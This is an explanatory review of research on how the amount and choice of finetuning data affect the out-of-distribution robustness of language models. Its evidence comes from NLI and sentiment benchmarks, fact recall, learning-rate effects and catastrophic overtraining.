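The prompt experiments used BERT-base. The prompt contains a blank, and the model learns to fill it with a word that stands for the label, such as "great" for a positive review. BERT already learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so it needs fewer examples to get started. As the finetuning set grew, ordinary finetuning caught up on both sample efficiency and robustness, and the two methods gave essentially the same results by about 1,000 examples for NLI and 130 for sentiment analysis.

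Even with few examples, the advantage held only on average across test sets. For models finetuned on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, the prompt improved sample efficiency but not robustness.

The zero-shot results are harder to reconcile with the original argument. A zero-shot model can't have learned the quirks of the finetuning data, so it should lie above the line formed by prompt-finetuned models. Liu and colleagues tested BERT-base without finetuning and text-davinci-001, a much larger OpenAI model, and found that zero-shot performance was on that line or below it.

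This seems to conflict with the results from question answering, where zero-shot models did better than the trend. Different baselines may explain part of the conflict. Awadalla and colleagues compared zero-shot models with fully finetuned ones, while Liu and colleagues compared them with prompt-finetuned models, which are themselves more robust when data is scarce. But the baselines can't explain all of it, because the zero-shot models in the question-answering study also did better than prompt-finetuned ones. The kind of task may also matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that zero-shot and few-shot models could do better at generating text, which resembles their pretraining, than at choosing a label. This is plausible because the zero-shot question-answering models generated their answers, but neither study tested it directly.

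Liu and colleagues tested the effect of model size with five versions of BERT, from 2 layers to 24. Larger versions needed less data to reach the same ID accuracy on every task, but at that accuracy they were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. Even there, BERT-large was no more robust than BERT-base below about 92% ID accuracy on IMDb. The BERT-large models below that accuracy were finetuned on fewer than 1,000 examples, and Liu and colleagues suspect that finetuning a model of that size on so little data was unstable.

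They compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). More pretraining text didn't change average robustness in question answering, but it did help when the model was finetuned on SQuAD and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, so an average can hide a gain on a particular test set.

### When a larger model is less robust

The sentiment result reversed for one pair of datasets. When Liu and colleagues finetuned models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, larger models were less robust than smaller ones.

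They explain this by the length of IMDb reviews, which are much longer than the sentences in SST-2. A larger model is better at judging a sentence, but finetuning on sentences doesn't teach it to weigh a long review in which the writer praises the acting and then complains about the plot. As models get larger, SST-2 accuracy therefore goes up while IMDb accuracy stays about the same.

An invented example shows why this counts as a loss of effective robustness. Suppose that, after finetuning on all of SST-2, a small model gets 85% on SST-2 and 80% on IMDb, and a large model gets 92% and 80%. The large model reaches 85% on SST-2 with far fewer examples, and at that point it might get only 76% on IMDb. At equal ID accuracy, the large model is then 4 points worse on IMDb, even though the two fully finetuned models do equally well there.

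Length is a sensible explanation, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing it, for example by shortening the IMDb reviews to see whether the reversal disappears. IMDb differs from SST-2 in other ways.

### One model, two amounts of data

These results count against the broad claim that anything that lets a model learn from fewer examples also makes it more robust. They don't refute the narrower claim that the same model is more robust when finetuned on fewer examples, because the models that Liu and colleagues compared also differed in size, finetuning method or pretraining. If increasing a model's size makes it less robust on some shift and finetuning it on less data makes it more robust, the two effects could cancel out.

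A direct test would finetune two copies of a model, one on a small dataset until training ends, and the other on a large dataset only until it matches the first copy's ID accuracy. Any difference in OOD accuracy would then come from the data or from the amount of training, and varying the learning rate and number of steps could separate the two. None of the studies above ran this test, and it is not obvious which copy would be more robust. In the image experiments, models were most robust partway through finetuning, so stopping early on the large dataset might produce the more robust model.

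Boglioni and colleagues (2026) published some accuracies that allow a rough version of this comparison. They finetuned models on 32, 64 and 128 NLI examples, using LoRA and a prompt, and tested each on seven other NLI datasets. They removed all neutral pairs, so chance accuracy is 50%. SmolLM 3B already had high ID accuracy with 64 examples, and using 128 changed that accuracy only a little. The table gives accuracies averaged over three runs.

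| Test set | SNLI, 64 examples | SNLI, 128 examples | MultiNLI, 64 examples | MultiNLI, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset (ID) | 96.8% | 97.3% | 90.3% | 93.7% |
| MultiNLI | 88.5% | 90.5% | – | – |
| SNLI | – | – | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| WNLI | 67.0% | 66.0% | 61.4% | 57.7% |
| SciTail | 63.9% | 62.6% | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| RTE | 73.9% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| HANS | 70.2% | 68.8% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
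| ANLI | 62.7% | 65.0% | 63.5% | 62.9% |
| PAWS | 75.2% | 76.3% | 70.1% | 68.7% |

The models finetuned on SNLI have almost the same ID accuracy with 64 examples as with 128, and they are no more robust overall with 64. OOD accuracy averages 71.6% with 64 examples and 71.9% with 128. The models finetuned on 64 examples do better on three test sets and worse on three.

For the models finetuned on MultiNLI, by contrast, ID accuracy was 3.4 points lower with 64 examples than with the larger set, but OOD accuracy was higher on six of the seven test sets. The exception was SNLI, the test set most like MultiNLI. On HANS, accuracy was 4.7 points higher, and the standard deviation across runs was below one point at both sizes. For this model and this finetuning set, less data also gave better effective robustness.

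This evidence is weak because it comes from one model, with three runs per setting and very small finetuning sets, and the runs on 128 examples were also about twice as long. Results for the larger models in the same experiments are too noisy to answer the question. When OPT 30B was finetuned on 128 SNLI examples instead of 64, its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 78.8% to 86.0% and its HANS accuracy fell from 64.7% to 58.8%, but HANS scores varied between runs by 4 to 6 points. If anything, the tables suggest that the answer depends on the OOD test set.

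### Does a result on one test set carry over to others?

Many studies use a single OOD test set, often HANS, and treat a good score as a sign that the model generalises. That would be reasonable if a model that does well on one shift tends to do well on others, which is what Boglioni and colleagues set out to test.

Scores on two OOD test sets would often correlate anyway, because both tend to rise with ID accuracy, so Boglioni and colleagues first removed the part that ID accuracy explains. They saved checkpoints throughout finetuning and, for each OOD test set $d$, fitted a curve $f_d$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. At checkpoint $t$, the remainder is

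$$e^{d}_{t} = s^{d}_{t} - f_d(s^{ID}_{t})$$

where $s^{d}_{t}$ is accuracy on test set $d$ and $s^{ID}_{t}$ is ID accuracy. This is effective robustness with a different baseline, one fitted to checkpoints of a single model instead of to many models. The last step is to correlate the remainders for two test sets. A positive value, called a partial correlation, means that when a checkpoint does better on one set than its ID accuracy predicts, it tends to do so on the other as well.

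The December 2025 preprint by Boglioni and colleagues covered OPT and OLMo2, two families of open models. The version published in July 2026 added SmolLM 3B. The table shows some of the partial correlations after finetuning on 128 MultiNLI examples.

| Model | HANS and PAWS | RTE and ANLI | SNLI and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.57 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.59 | −0.95 | −0.33 |
| OLMo2 32B | −0.49 | 0.62 | −0.88 |
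| SmolLM 3B | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Progress on HANS went with progress on PAWS in three of these models, as one would expect of two datasets built from sentence pairs that share most of their words, but not in OLMo2 32B. RTE and ANLI had a strong negative correlation in OLMo2 13B and a positive one in OLMo2 32B. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent trend by model family, model size or finetuning dataset.

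They do see a hopeful sign in SmolLM, which they describe as generalising more stably than OPT because its average partial correlation is higher. After finetuning on MultiNLI, it clearly is higher, with published values averaging 0.61 for SmolLM 3B and 0.02 for OPT 2.7B. After finetuning on SNLI, however, the averages are 0.12 and 0.14, so the improvement may be specific to MultiNLI.

The values also depend on the fitted curve. In the preprint, Boglioni and colleagues thought that using a straight line instead of a flexible curve had only a minor impact. In the published version, they say the choice matters, and they prefer the flexible curve because it fits better and leaves no visible trend in the residuals. For OPT 30B finetuned on MultiNLI, for example, the partial correlation between SNLI and WNLI is 0.51 with the flexible curve and −0.87 with the straight line, so any single value is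 weak evidence. With either kind of curve, though, the correlations vary too much between models for one test set to represent the others.

The raw OOD accuracies support the same advice. Every model did poorly on at least one test set, even though each test set had at least one model that did well on it. OPT 30B finetuned on 128 SNLI examples got 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. It would have looked robust if tested only on MultiNLI. These results concern only NLI, and Boglioni and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the test sets were in the models' pretraining data.

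### Which OOD test sets are still hard?

An OOD test set can also mislead because it has become too easy. If finetuned models do as well on it as on ID data, the amount of finetuning data can make hardly any difference. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked which commonly used OOD tests finetuned models still do worse on than on ID data.

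They went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 common pairings of a finetuning dataset with an OOD or deliberately difficult test set. They finetuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the full finetuning datasets. They considered an OOD test set no longer challenging if at least one model had over 90% ID accuracy and was at most 3 points less accurate on the OOD data. Fourteen pairings met that standard, often with quite a small model.

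One was MultiNLI to SNLI, a pairing used in much of the work above, including the comparison where finetuning with a prompt did not improve robustness. Gupta and colleagues recommend DNLI, a set of NLI pairs from dialogues, as a harder test for models finetuned on MultiNLI. Sentiment classifiers also did well on the difficult test sets for their task. For example, the best model lost only 2.1 points on IMDb reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment.

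Other test sets remained difficult. These are the best scores by any model with at least 85% ID performance:

- On ANLI, which people wrote to fool NLI models, the best accuracies were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on its three successive rounds.
- On PAWS-QQP, the best accuracy was 50.9%.
- On NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, two reading-comprehension sets, the best F1 scores were 66.6 and 66.5.

Accuracy on HANS depended on the kind of pair. The hypothesis either reuses words from the premise in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete grammatical phrase. After full finetuning, the best accuracy was 98.9% on pairs with reordered words, but only 70.3% on copied stretches and 71.2% on copied phrases. The few-shot experiments by Mosbach and colleagues used only the pairs with reordered words, and their best models got about two-thirds of them right after finetuning on 16 examples.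 With the right model, full finetuning can therefore nearly solve a test that looks hard after few-shot finetuning. A single HANS score may reflect mostly the easy kind of pair or mostly the hard kinds.

Whether a test set is solved depends on the model as well as the data, and newer models will have solved more test sets. BERT-base had plenty of room to improve when Liu and colleagues finetuned it on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI, but a current model finetuned on the same data may have almost none. Finding no effect of data quantity there would be weak evidence about harder shifts such as ANLI, where even the best fully finetuned models in the audit made many mistakes.

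## Can more finetuning data make a large language model less robust than it was before?

Finetuning can make a large language model less accurate on out-of-distribution data than it was before, even as its in-distribution accuracy rises. There is less evidence that this drop keeps growing with more examples. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored about 5 points lower on hard test sets after finetuning on 5,000 examples, and only slightly lower still after 20,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, seems to matter at least as much as the number of examples.

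These results are for plain OOD accuracy. But when finetuning raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, effective robustness also falls, as long as the baseline rises with ID accuracy.

### GPT-4o-mini and Gemini before and after finetuning

Stacey and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash on 10,000 SNLI examples, using the companies' paid finetuning services. They tested both models on SNLI and eleven other NLI test sets, and classed a test set as hard if the finetuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The scores before finetuning come from the same models with three examples in the prompt, and the scores after finetuning are averages over five runs.

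| Test set | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 85.02 | 92.47 | 82.39 | 92.61 |
| **Hard sets, average** | 64.75 | 59.62 | 76.85 | 65.90 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.00 | 65.98 | 79.70 | 72.68 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 63.90 | 58.10 | 71.50 | 64.10 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 58.33 | 55.38 | 67.08 | 61.45 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.60 | 56.20 | 92.30 | 75.76 |
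| INLI, implied | 60.80 | 61.42 | 85.10 | 58.82 |
| WANLI | 64.88 | 60.62 | 65.42 | 62.61 |
| **Easier sets, average** | 83.03 | 79.63 | 79.15 | 81.38 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 84.62 | 86.93 | 83.24 | 88.30 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 85.09 | 87.24 | 82.45 | 88.54 |
| FEVER | 73.53 | 71.21 | 72.90 | 71.56 |
| SciTail | 84.62 | 72.55 | 72.58 | 73.42 |
| INLI, other | 87.30 | 80.21 | 84.60 | 85.09 |

Gemini lost accuracy on all six hard sets and GPT-4o-mini on five of them. On the easier sets, GPT-4o-mini got worse on average but Gemini got better. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from the two MultiNLI sets, the ones most like SNLI. (The two sets differ in whether their genres appear in MultiNLI's own training data, which makes no difference to a model finetuned on SNLI.)

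For GPT-4o-mini, the contrast between hard and easier sets depends on how Stacey and colleagues grouped them. They used scores from after finetuning, so a test set could be classed as hard because finetuning had lowered the model's score on it so much. This happened with the first round of ANLI, where GPT-4o-mini scored 77% before finetuning. If that set is moved to the easier group, the average loss is 4.0 points on the hard sets and 4.7 on the easier ones.

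About two-thirds of Gemini's loss on the hard sets came from COPA-NLI and the implied part of INLI. In COPA-NLI, the model judges which of two causes or effects is more likely, such as whether an item came in bubble wrap because it was fragile or because it was small. In the implied part of INLI, the hypotheses are conclusions a reader would draw even though the premise doesn't state them. For example, one premise describes neighbours whispering as a woman drops an empty chip bag on her overgrown lawn, and the correct label is entailment for the hypothesis that they dislike how she neglects her property.

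SNLI's instructions, however, required entailed sentences to be definitely true, and the neighbours might be whispering about something else. A model that has learned this standard could reasonably answer "neutral". Some of Gemini's 26-point loss on this set may therefore reflect a stricter standard for entailment rather than weaker reasoning, though Stacey and colleagues didn't test this.

The finetuned models also answered without reasoning step by step first. The three examples in the prompt showed the original models how to reason before choosing a label, but the finetuning examples contained no reasoning. This difference could explain some of the loss. Testing the original models with the same three examples, but without the written reasoning, would show how much.

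Even after the loss, both finetuned models scored well above encoder models on the hard sets. DeBERTa-large, finetuned on all of SNLI, averaged 48.4% on those sets and 79.5% on the easier ones.

### Did more examples make the loss worse?

A single finetuning set of 10,000 examples can't show how the loss depends on quantity. In an appendix, Stacey and colleagues also give results for GPT-4o-mini with half and twice as many:

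| Finetuning examples | SNLI (ID) | Hard sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| 5,000 | 92.18 | 59.71 | 80.95 |
| 10,000 | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| 20,000 | 92.78 | 59.57 | 79.18 |

(The caption to these results gives the trend the wrong way round.)

On the hard sets, almost all of the drop occurred by 5,000 examples, and quadrupling the data after that added only 0.14 points to it. There are no results for smaller finetuning sets, so the drop could have come after a hundred examples or after several thousand. We would expect a sudden drop that then levels off if much of it came from the change in how the model answers, since that change happens at every data size.

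Accuracy on the easier sets kept falling, by 1.8 points between 5,000 and 20,000 examples. Most of this drop came from SciTail, a set of science questions, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 69.7%. SciTail scores varied by about 3 points between runs at 10,000 examples, so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Finetuning can raise average OOD accuracy while lowering accuracy on some tests. When Stacey and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 maths problems, its accuracy on similar problems rose from 29.0% to 49.1%, and its average accuracy on seven other maths tests rose from 15.9% to 19.1%. Nearly all of the OOD gain came from one test, MinervaMath, where accuracy more than doubled. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 20.0% to 16.5%.

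### Changing the examples without adding more

Stacey and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the loss without using more data. They kept the budget at 10,000 examples, which cost about $5 for GPT-4o-mini, and replaced up to 500 examples per label. Some of the replacements came from the rest of SNLI:

- **Uncertain pairs.** They ran the finetuned model on another 10,000 pairs and kept those with the highest entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$. Probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.11, while 40%, 35% and 25% have an entropy of 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.
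- **Difficult pairs.** They prompted the original model to rate each pair's difficulty from 1 to 10 and kept the highest-rated ones.
- **Joined hypotheses.** They combined three hypotheses about the same premise. The result is a contradiction if any of the three contradicts the premise, neutral if none does but at least one is neutral, and an entailment otherwise.
- **Misclassified pairs.** They kept pairs that the finetuned model got wrong.

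The other replacements were synthetic. The original GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs on subjects from farming to legal contracts, with either one-sentence or four-sentence premises. For the most complex kind, the researchers also prompted it to write hypotheses that relate to several parts of the premise. The model then labelled each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose eight labels all agreed.

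The table shows how each replacement changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with finetuning on the original 10,000 examples.

| Replacement examples | Hard sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random SNLI pairs | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Uncertain pairs | +1.45 | +0.65 |
| Joined hypotheses | +1.15 | −0.70 |
| Difficult pairs | +0.84 | +0.29 |
| Misclassified pairs | −0.23 | −1.01 |
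| Synthetic, short and simple | −0.81 | +3.66 |
| Synthetic, long and simple | −1.19 | +2.83 |
| Synthetic, long and complex | +1.25 | +2.61 |

Simple synthetic pairs were enough to undo the loss on the easier sets. With the short pairs, GPT-4o-mini averaged 83.3%, slightly above its score before finetuning. On the hard sets, the best method recovered less than a third of the loss from finetuning. Even that may be an overestimate, because the gain from uncertain pairs shrank to 0.94 points when Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 runs. This smaller gain was statistically significant, while the gain with five runs was not.

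Misclassified pairs probably didn't help because so many had wrong labels. The researchers checked 50 pairs from each method by hand and disagreed with the labels on 54% of the misclassified pairs, 24% of the uncertain ones, and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Label quality also mattered for the complex synthetic pairs. Without the eight-label check, the finetuned model averaged 58.6% on the hard sets, a point below the model finetuned on the original examples.

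With 1,000 uncertain pairs per label swapped in instead of 500, accuracy on the hard sets was slightly lower than with no replacements.

The complex synthetic pairs also helped Gemini, adding 2.2 points on the easier sets and 2.8 on the hard ones, where this recovered about a quarter of its loss. But the same method lowered the accuracy of Cohere's Command R on the hard sets by 1.2 points.

For GPT-4o-mini, the choice of examples could matter more than their number. Replacing at most 15% of the finetuning set changed accuracy on the easier test sets by −1.0 to +3.7 points, while increasing the finetuning set from 5,000 to 20,000 examples lowered it by 1.8 points.

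### When 240 facts work better than 1,920

The LLaMA-3 models that Ye and colleagues finetuned recalled facts best after finetuning on about 240 questions. The researchers had sorted the facts by how often the pretrained model completed them correctly, over 21 phrasings and ten attempts at each.

The headline loss of 14% seems to reflect both more data and less familiar facts. It comes from comparing LLaMA-3-8B finetuned on 1,920 facts that it never got right with the same model finetuned on 240 facts that it got right between a quarter and half of the time. When the facts were unfamiliar at both dataset sizes, the reported loss in ID accuracy was 8.9 points.

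The table gives accuracies for the LLaMA-3-8B models that Ye and colleagues used to study parameter changes. The last column shows accuracies after they restored 10% of the model's parameters to their values before finetuning.

| How often the pretrained model got the facts right | ID, 240 facts | ID, 1,920 facts | OOD, 240 facts | OOD, 1,920 facts | OOD, 1,920 facts, 10% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
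| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| Up to a quarter of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 52.4% | 55.1% |
| A quarter to half | 59.3% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| Half to three-quarters | 59.1% | 57.7% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| More than three-quarters | 54.0% | 55.2% | 50.7% | 51.7% | 54.3% |

The larger finetuning set lowered accuracy most when it consisted of unfamiliar facts, which lowered accuracy more on ID questions than on OOD ones. OOD accuracy fell by at most 3 points and rose slightly in two of the table's five rows. The decline may be larger than these results suggest, however. When Ye and colleagues averaged several runs, OOD accuracy after finetuning on 1,920 unfamiliar facts was about 3 points lower than the figure in the table.

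The experiment also doesn't show that finetuning on 1,920 facts made the model worse than it was originally, because it compares finetuned models with each other, not with the pretrained model on the same questions.

To see how far finetuning had moved the model, Ye and colleagues looked at facts that the pretrained model knew well. They took the ten words or word pieces that the finetuned model considered likeliest to begin the answer, and compared their probabilities before and after finetuning:

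$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the finetuned model's probability for option $i$ and $p'_i$ is the pretrained model's, with each model's ten probabilities rescaled to add up to one. The difference is zero when the two models agree exactly. It fell as the finetuning set grew from 60 to 240 facts, then rose, most steeply for facts that the pretrained model rarely or never got right. Accuracy fell as the difference grew.

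The restoration experiment gives stronger evidence that unnecessary parameter changes cause part of the loss. Ye and colleagues ranked parameters by relative change, $|s_i - p_i|/|p_i|$, where $p_i$ is now a parameter's value before finetuning and $s_i$ its value afterwards. The 1% of parameters that changed most accounted for about 70% of the total change. After the researchers reset the top 10% to their original values, the models finetuned on 1,920 facts had higher OOD accuracy in every row of the table than the models finetuned on 240 facts with no parameters reset.

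So the larger sets taught the model something useful, but the harmful changes hid it. However, resetting 60% of the parameters reduced accuracy to almost zero, and the best proportion to reset depended on the data. Averaging the finetuned and pretrained models is a gentler way to undo part of the change.

### Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage

Finetuning can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the finetuning data. Researchers often call these tasks OOD too, but losing the ability to follow instructions is different from failing on a new kind of NLI example. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that finetuning lowered scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points on general capabilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages. (SFT means supervised finetuning, the kind discussed here.) In one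 case, maths accuracy rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about the format of its answers.

Finetuning can hurt a model much more in some subjects than in others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), Llama3-8B-Instruct got worse in all fourteen subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, after finetuning on the reasoning dataset LIMO. Its score fell by 12.0% in engineering and 5.7% in physics, but only 0.3% in history and 0.1% in business.

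How much a model loses in finetuning may depend on how much pretraining it had. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They finetuned each copy on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for teaching a model to be a helpful assistant. Before finetuning, the copies with more pretraining were better. After finetuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token copy did about as well as one with half as much pretraining.

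Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It concerns the amount of pretraining data, not finetuning data, but it shows that the same finetuning set can harm one version of a model more than another.

They looked for the cause in much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, which they pretrained themselves on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. Instead of finetuning these models straight away, they first added random noise to the parameters:

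$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 \Sigma)$$

where $\theta$ is the pretrained model's parameters, $\Sigma$ sets the relative scale of the noise for each parameter and $\gamma$ sets its overall strength. They then measured perplexity on general web text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining.

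At first, extra pretraining improves a model by more than it increases the damage from noise, but eventually the damage grows faster than the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that longer pretraining lowers a model's perplexity from 20 to 18, but the same noise now adds 4 instead of 1. After the noise is added, the longer-trained model has a perplexity of 22, compared with 21 for the model trained for less time.

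Finetuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Higher learning rates did more damage, and more pretraining became harmful at an earlier point.

It isn't clear how much catastrophic overtraining affects current models, which have far more pretraining than OLMo-1B but also many more parameters. Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The effect might appear in larger models with still more pretraining, but their experiments don't show this.

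### How a smaller learning rate can reduce the loss

If larger parameter changes reduce robustness more, a lower learning rate should help. But it might help only because the model learns less from the finetuning data, so a fair comparison should use models that have learned the data equally well.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) finetuned four models of about a billion parameters each (two versions of OLMo, plus Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates. They tracked each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. Every model lost some accuracy, but at the same finetuning loss, which measures how well a model fits its finetuning examples, models finetuned at lower learning rates kept more of their accuracy.

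Rofin and colleagues explain this by comparing what one update gains with what it changes. Along the direction of an update, the finetuning loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so doubling the step less than doubles the improvement. The change in the model's internal representations, however, grows roughly in proportion to the step. If a step of size $\alpha$ lowers the loss from $\ell(0)$ to $\ell(\alpha)$, the change per unit of improvement is proportional to

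$$\frac{\alpha}{\ell(0)-\ell(\alpha)}$$

and this ratio increases with $\alpha$. As an invented example, suppose that doubling the step gives 1.5 times the improvement. The model then needs two-thirds as many steps to reach the same loss, but each step changes its representations twice as much, for a total change about a third larger.

An earlier paper, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that smaller learning rates gave a better trade-off between the finetuning task and general abilities. Rofin and colleagues describe the protection as partial, so a low learning rate may not fully prevent the damage. Both papers recommend the smallest learning rate that doesn't harm ID performance. But Rofin and colleagues compared models by training loss, so their results can't show how low the learning rate can go before accuracy on new ID examples suffers.

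Rofin and colleagues also offer a different explanation for catastrophic overtraining. They argue that lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, as developers usually do, makes the model more fragile by moving it into a sharper part of the loss landscape, where small parameter changes alter the loss more.

A one-parameter example shows why the learning rate limits sharpness. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness, an update with learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. When $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each update overshoots the minimum and leaves $x$ further from it than before. Training at a high learning rate therefore tends to keep a model out of very sharp regions, and cutting the rate to a tenth lets it settle in a region ten times as sharp. If finetuning starts in such a region with a high learning rate, its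 updates can easily push the model away from the minimum.

The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Its estimated sharpness stayed level during that time, then rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. The damage from finetuning rose at the same point. If token count alone were responsible, we would expect a steadier increase.

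However, when Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the learning rate, sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect the runs were too short or the different pretraining data affected the result. They don't claim to have proved that lowering the rate causes the fragility.

The results for small models in Springer and colleagues' experiments are also hard to explain this way. All of these models ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet those with more pretraining were still more fragile. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, which might explain the difference, but the amount of pretraining may have a separate effect.

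### Examples, updates or the size of updates?

The noise experiment shows that changing a model's parameters is enough to damage it, even without any finetuning examples, and that larger changes do more harm. More finetuning examples could therefore hurt a model simply because they usually mean more updates, each of which moves it further from its pretrained state.

But most of the damage seems to happen early in finetuning. In Rofin and colleagues' experiments, the models' representations changed fastest near the start. Models finetuned on another dataset, Tülu 3, lost general ability quickly at first and then stayed about the same. This resembles GPT-4o-mini's results on the hard NLI sets, where the loss was nearly the same at 5,000 and 20,000 examples.

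The 240-fact result is consistent with extra updates doing harm, but the number of examples rose along with the number of updates, so their effects can't be separated. Unfamiliar facts also did more damage than partly familiar ones when the number of facts and the number of updates were held constant.

Gemini lost about twice as much accuracy as GPT-4o-mini on the hard sets. Stacey and colleagues used each company's default settings, which meant 13 passes over the data for Gemini and two for GPT-4o-mini. The extra passes may explain Gemini's larger loss, but it is hard to tell because Gemini also started from a higher score and differs from GPT-4o-mini in many other ways.

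The learning-rate results are the best controlled, because they compare models that fit the finetuning data equally well. But they come from small models and tests of general ability, so a lower learning rate might not have protected Gemini on ANLI or COPA-NLI. None of these studies varied the number of different examples while keeping the number of updates and the learning rate fixed, so they can't show whether extra examples are themselves harmful.

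## Why does the amount of finetuning data change robustness?

More finetuning data can make a model more or less robust, depending largely on what the model learns about shortcuts from the extra examples. A small dataset may contain no counterexamples (examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong label), so a model can't learn from it that the shortcut sometimes fails. But it may also be too small for the model to learn the shortcut at all. Researchers have tested both explanations on language models. Two other explanations concern how finetuning changes a model's internal features and which failures pretraining can prevent. The evidence for these comes mainly from image classifiers and is less relevant to the amount of data.

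The language experiments below are from 2020 to 2024 and used BERT and RoBERTa. Their scores are outdated, but the explanations may still apply to newer models.

### Small samples can miss the counterexamples

Pretrained models do better on HANS than models without pretraining. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), BERT-base got 49.9% on HANS, no better than guessing, when it was trained on MultiNLI from random starting weights. With pretraining, BERT-base got 62.5% and RoBERTa-large got 77.1%. Tu and colleagues found that, in addition to any grammar they learned in pretraining, these models needed counterexamples in the finetuning data to avoid relying on word overlap.

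In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 pairs (less than 0.2%), the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, so the number depends on the criterion. To test whether such pairs matter, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those with the most word overlap. Removing random pairs didn't change HANS accuracy, but removing the same number of high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. After they removed 6.4% of the training set this way, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing. That is about 25,000 pairs, so most of them had only partial overlap, and models seem to learn from these too.

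In another experiment, they trained BERT-base on QQP together with three related datasets and tested it on PAWS-QQP, where it got 45.9% accuracy. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered this to 44.3%, while removing 228 counterexamples lowered it to 38.2%. Accuracy on QQP itself was 91.3% in all three cases, so removing 0.06% of the QQP data lowered effective robustness as well as OOD accuracy.

Models also did best on the kind of HANS pair for which MultiNLI has the most counterexamples. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples have reordered words. BERT-base scored 75.8% on HANS pairs with reordered words, compared with 59.1% on copied phrases and 52.7% on copied stretches. The larger number of counterexamples may be why the best models in Gupta and colleagues' audit nearly solved the pairs with reordered words but not the other two kinds.

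We can calculate how often a random sample misses the counterexamples altogether. If they make up a share $p$ of a large dataset, the chance that $n$ random examples include none is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Random sample | Expected number, $p$ = 1% | Chance of none, $p$ = 1% | Expected number, MultiNLI | Chance of none, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.2 | 83% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.9 | 40% |
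| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 1.9 | 16% |

The MultiNLI columns use the count of 727.

But one counterexample is rarely enough. QQP has 247 pairs with exactly the same words but different meanings, and models finetuned on it still do badly on PAWS-QQP. Tu and colleagues also finetuned models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each test set. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS-QQP, even with all the examples. HANS was built from a few templates, while the PAWS-QQP sentences are longer and have more complicated grammar. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how hard the pattern is to learn.

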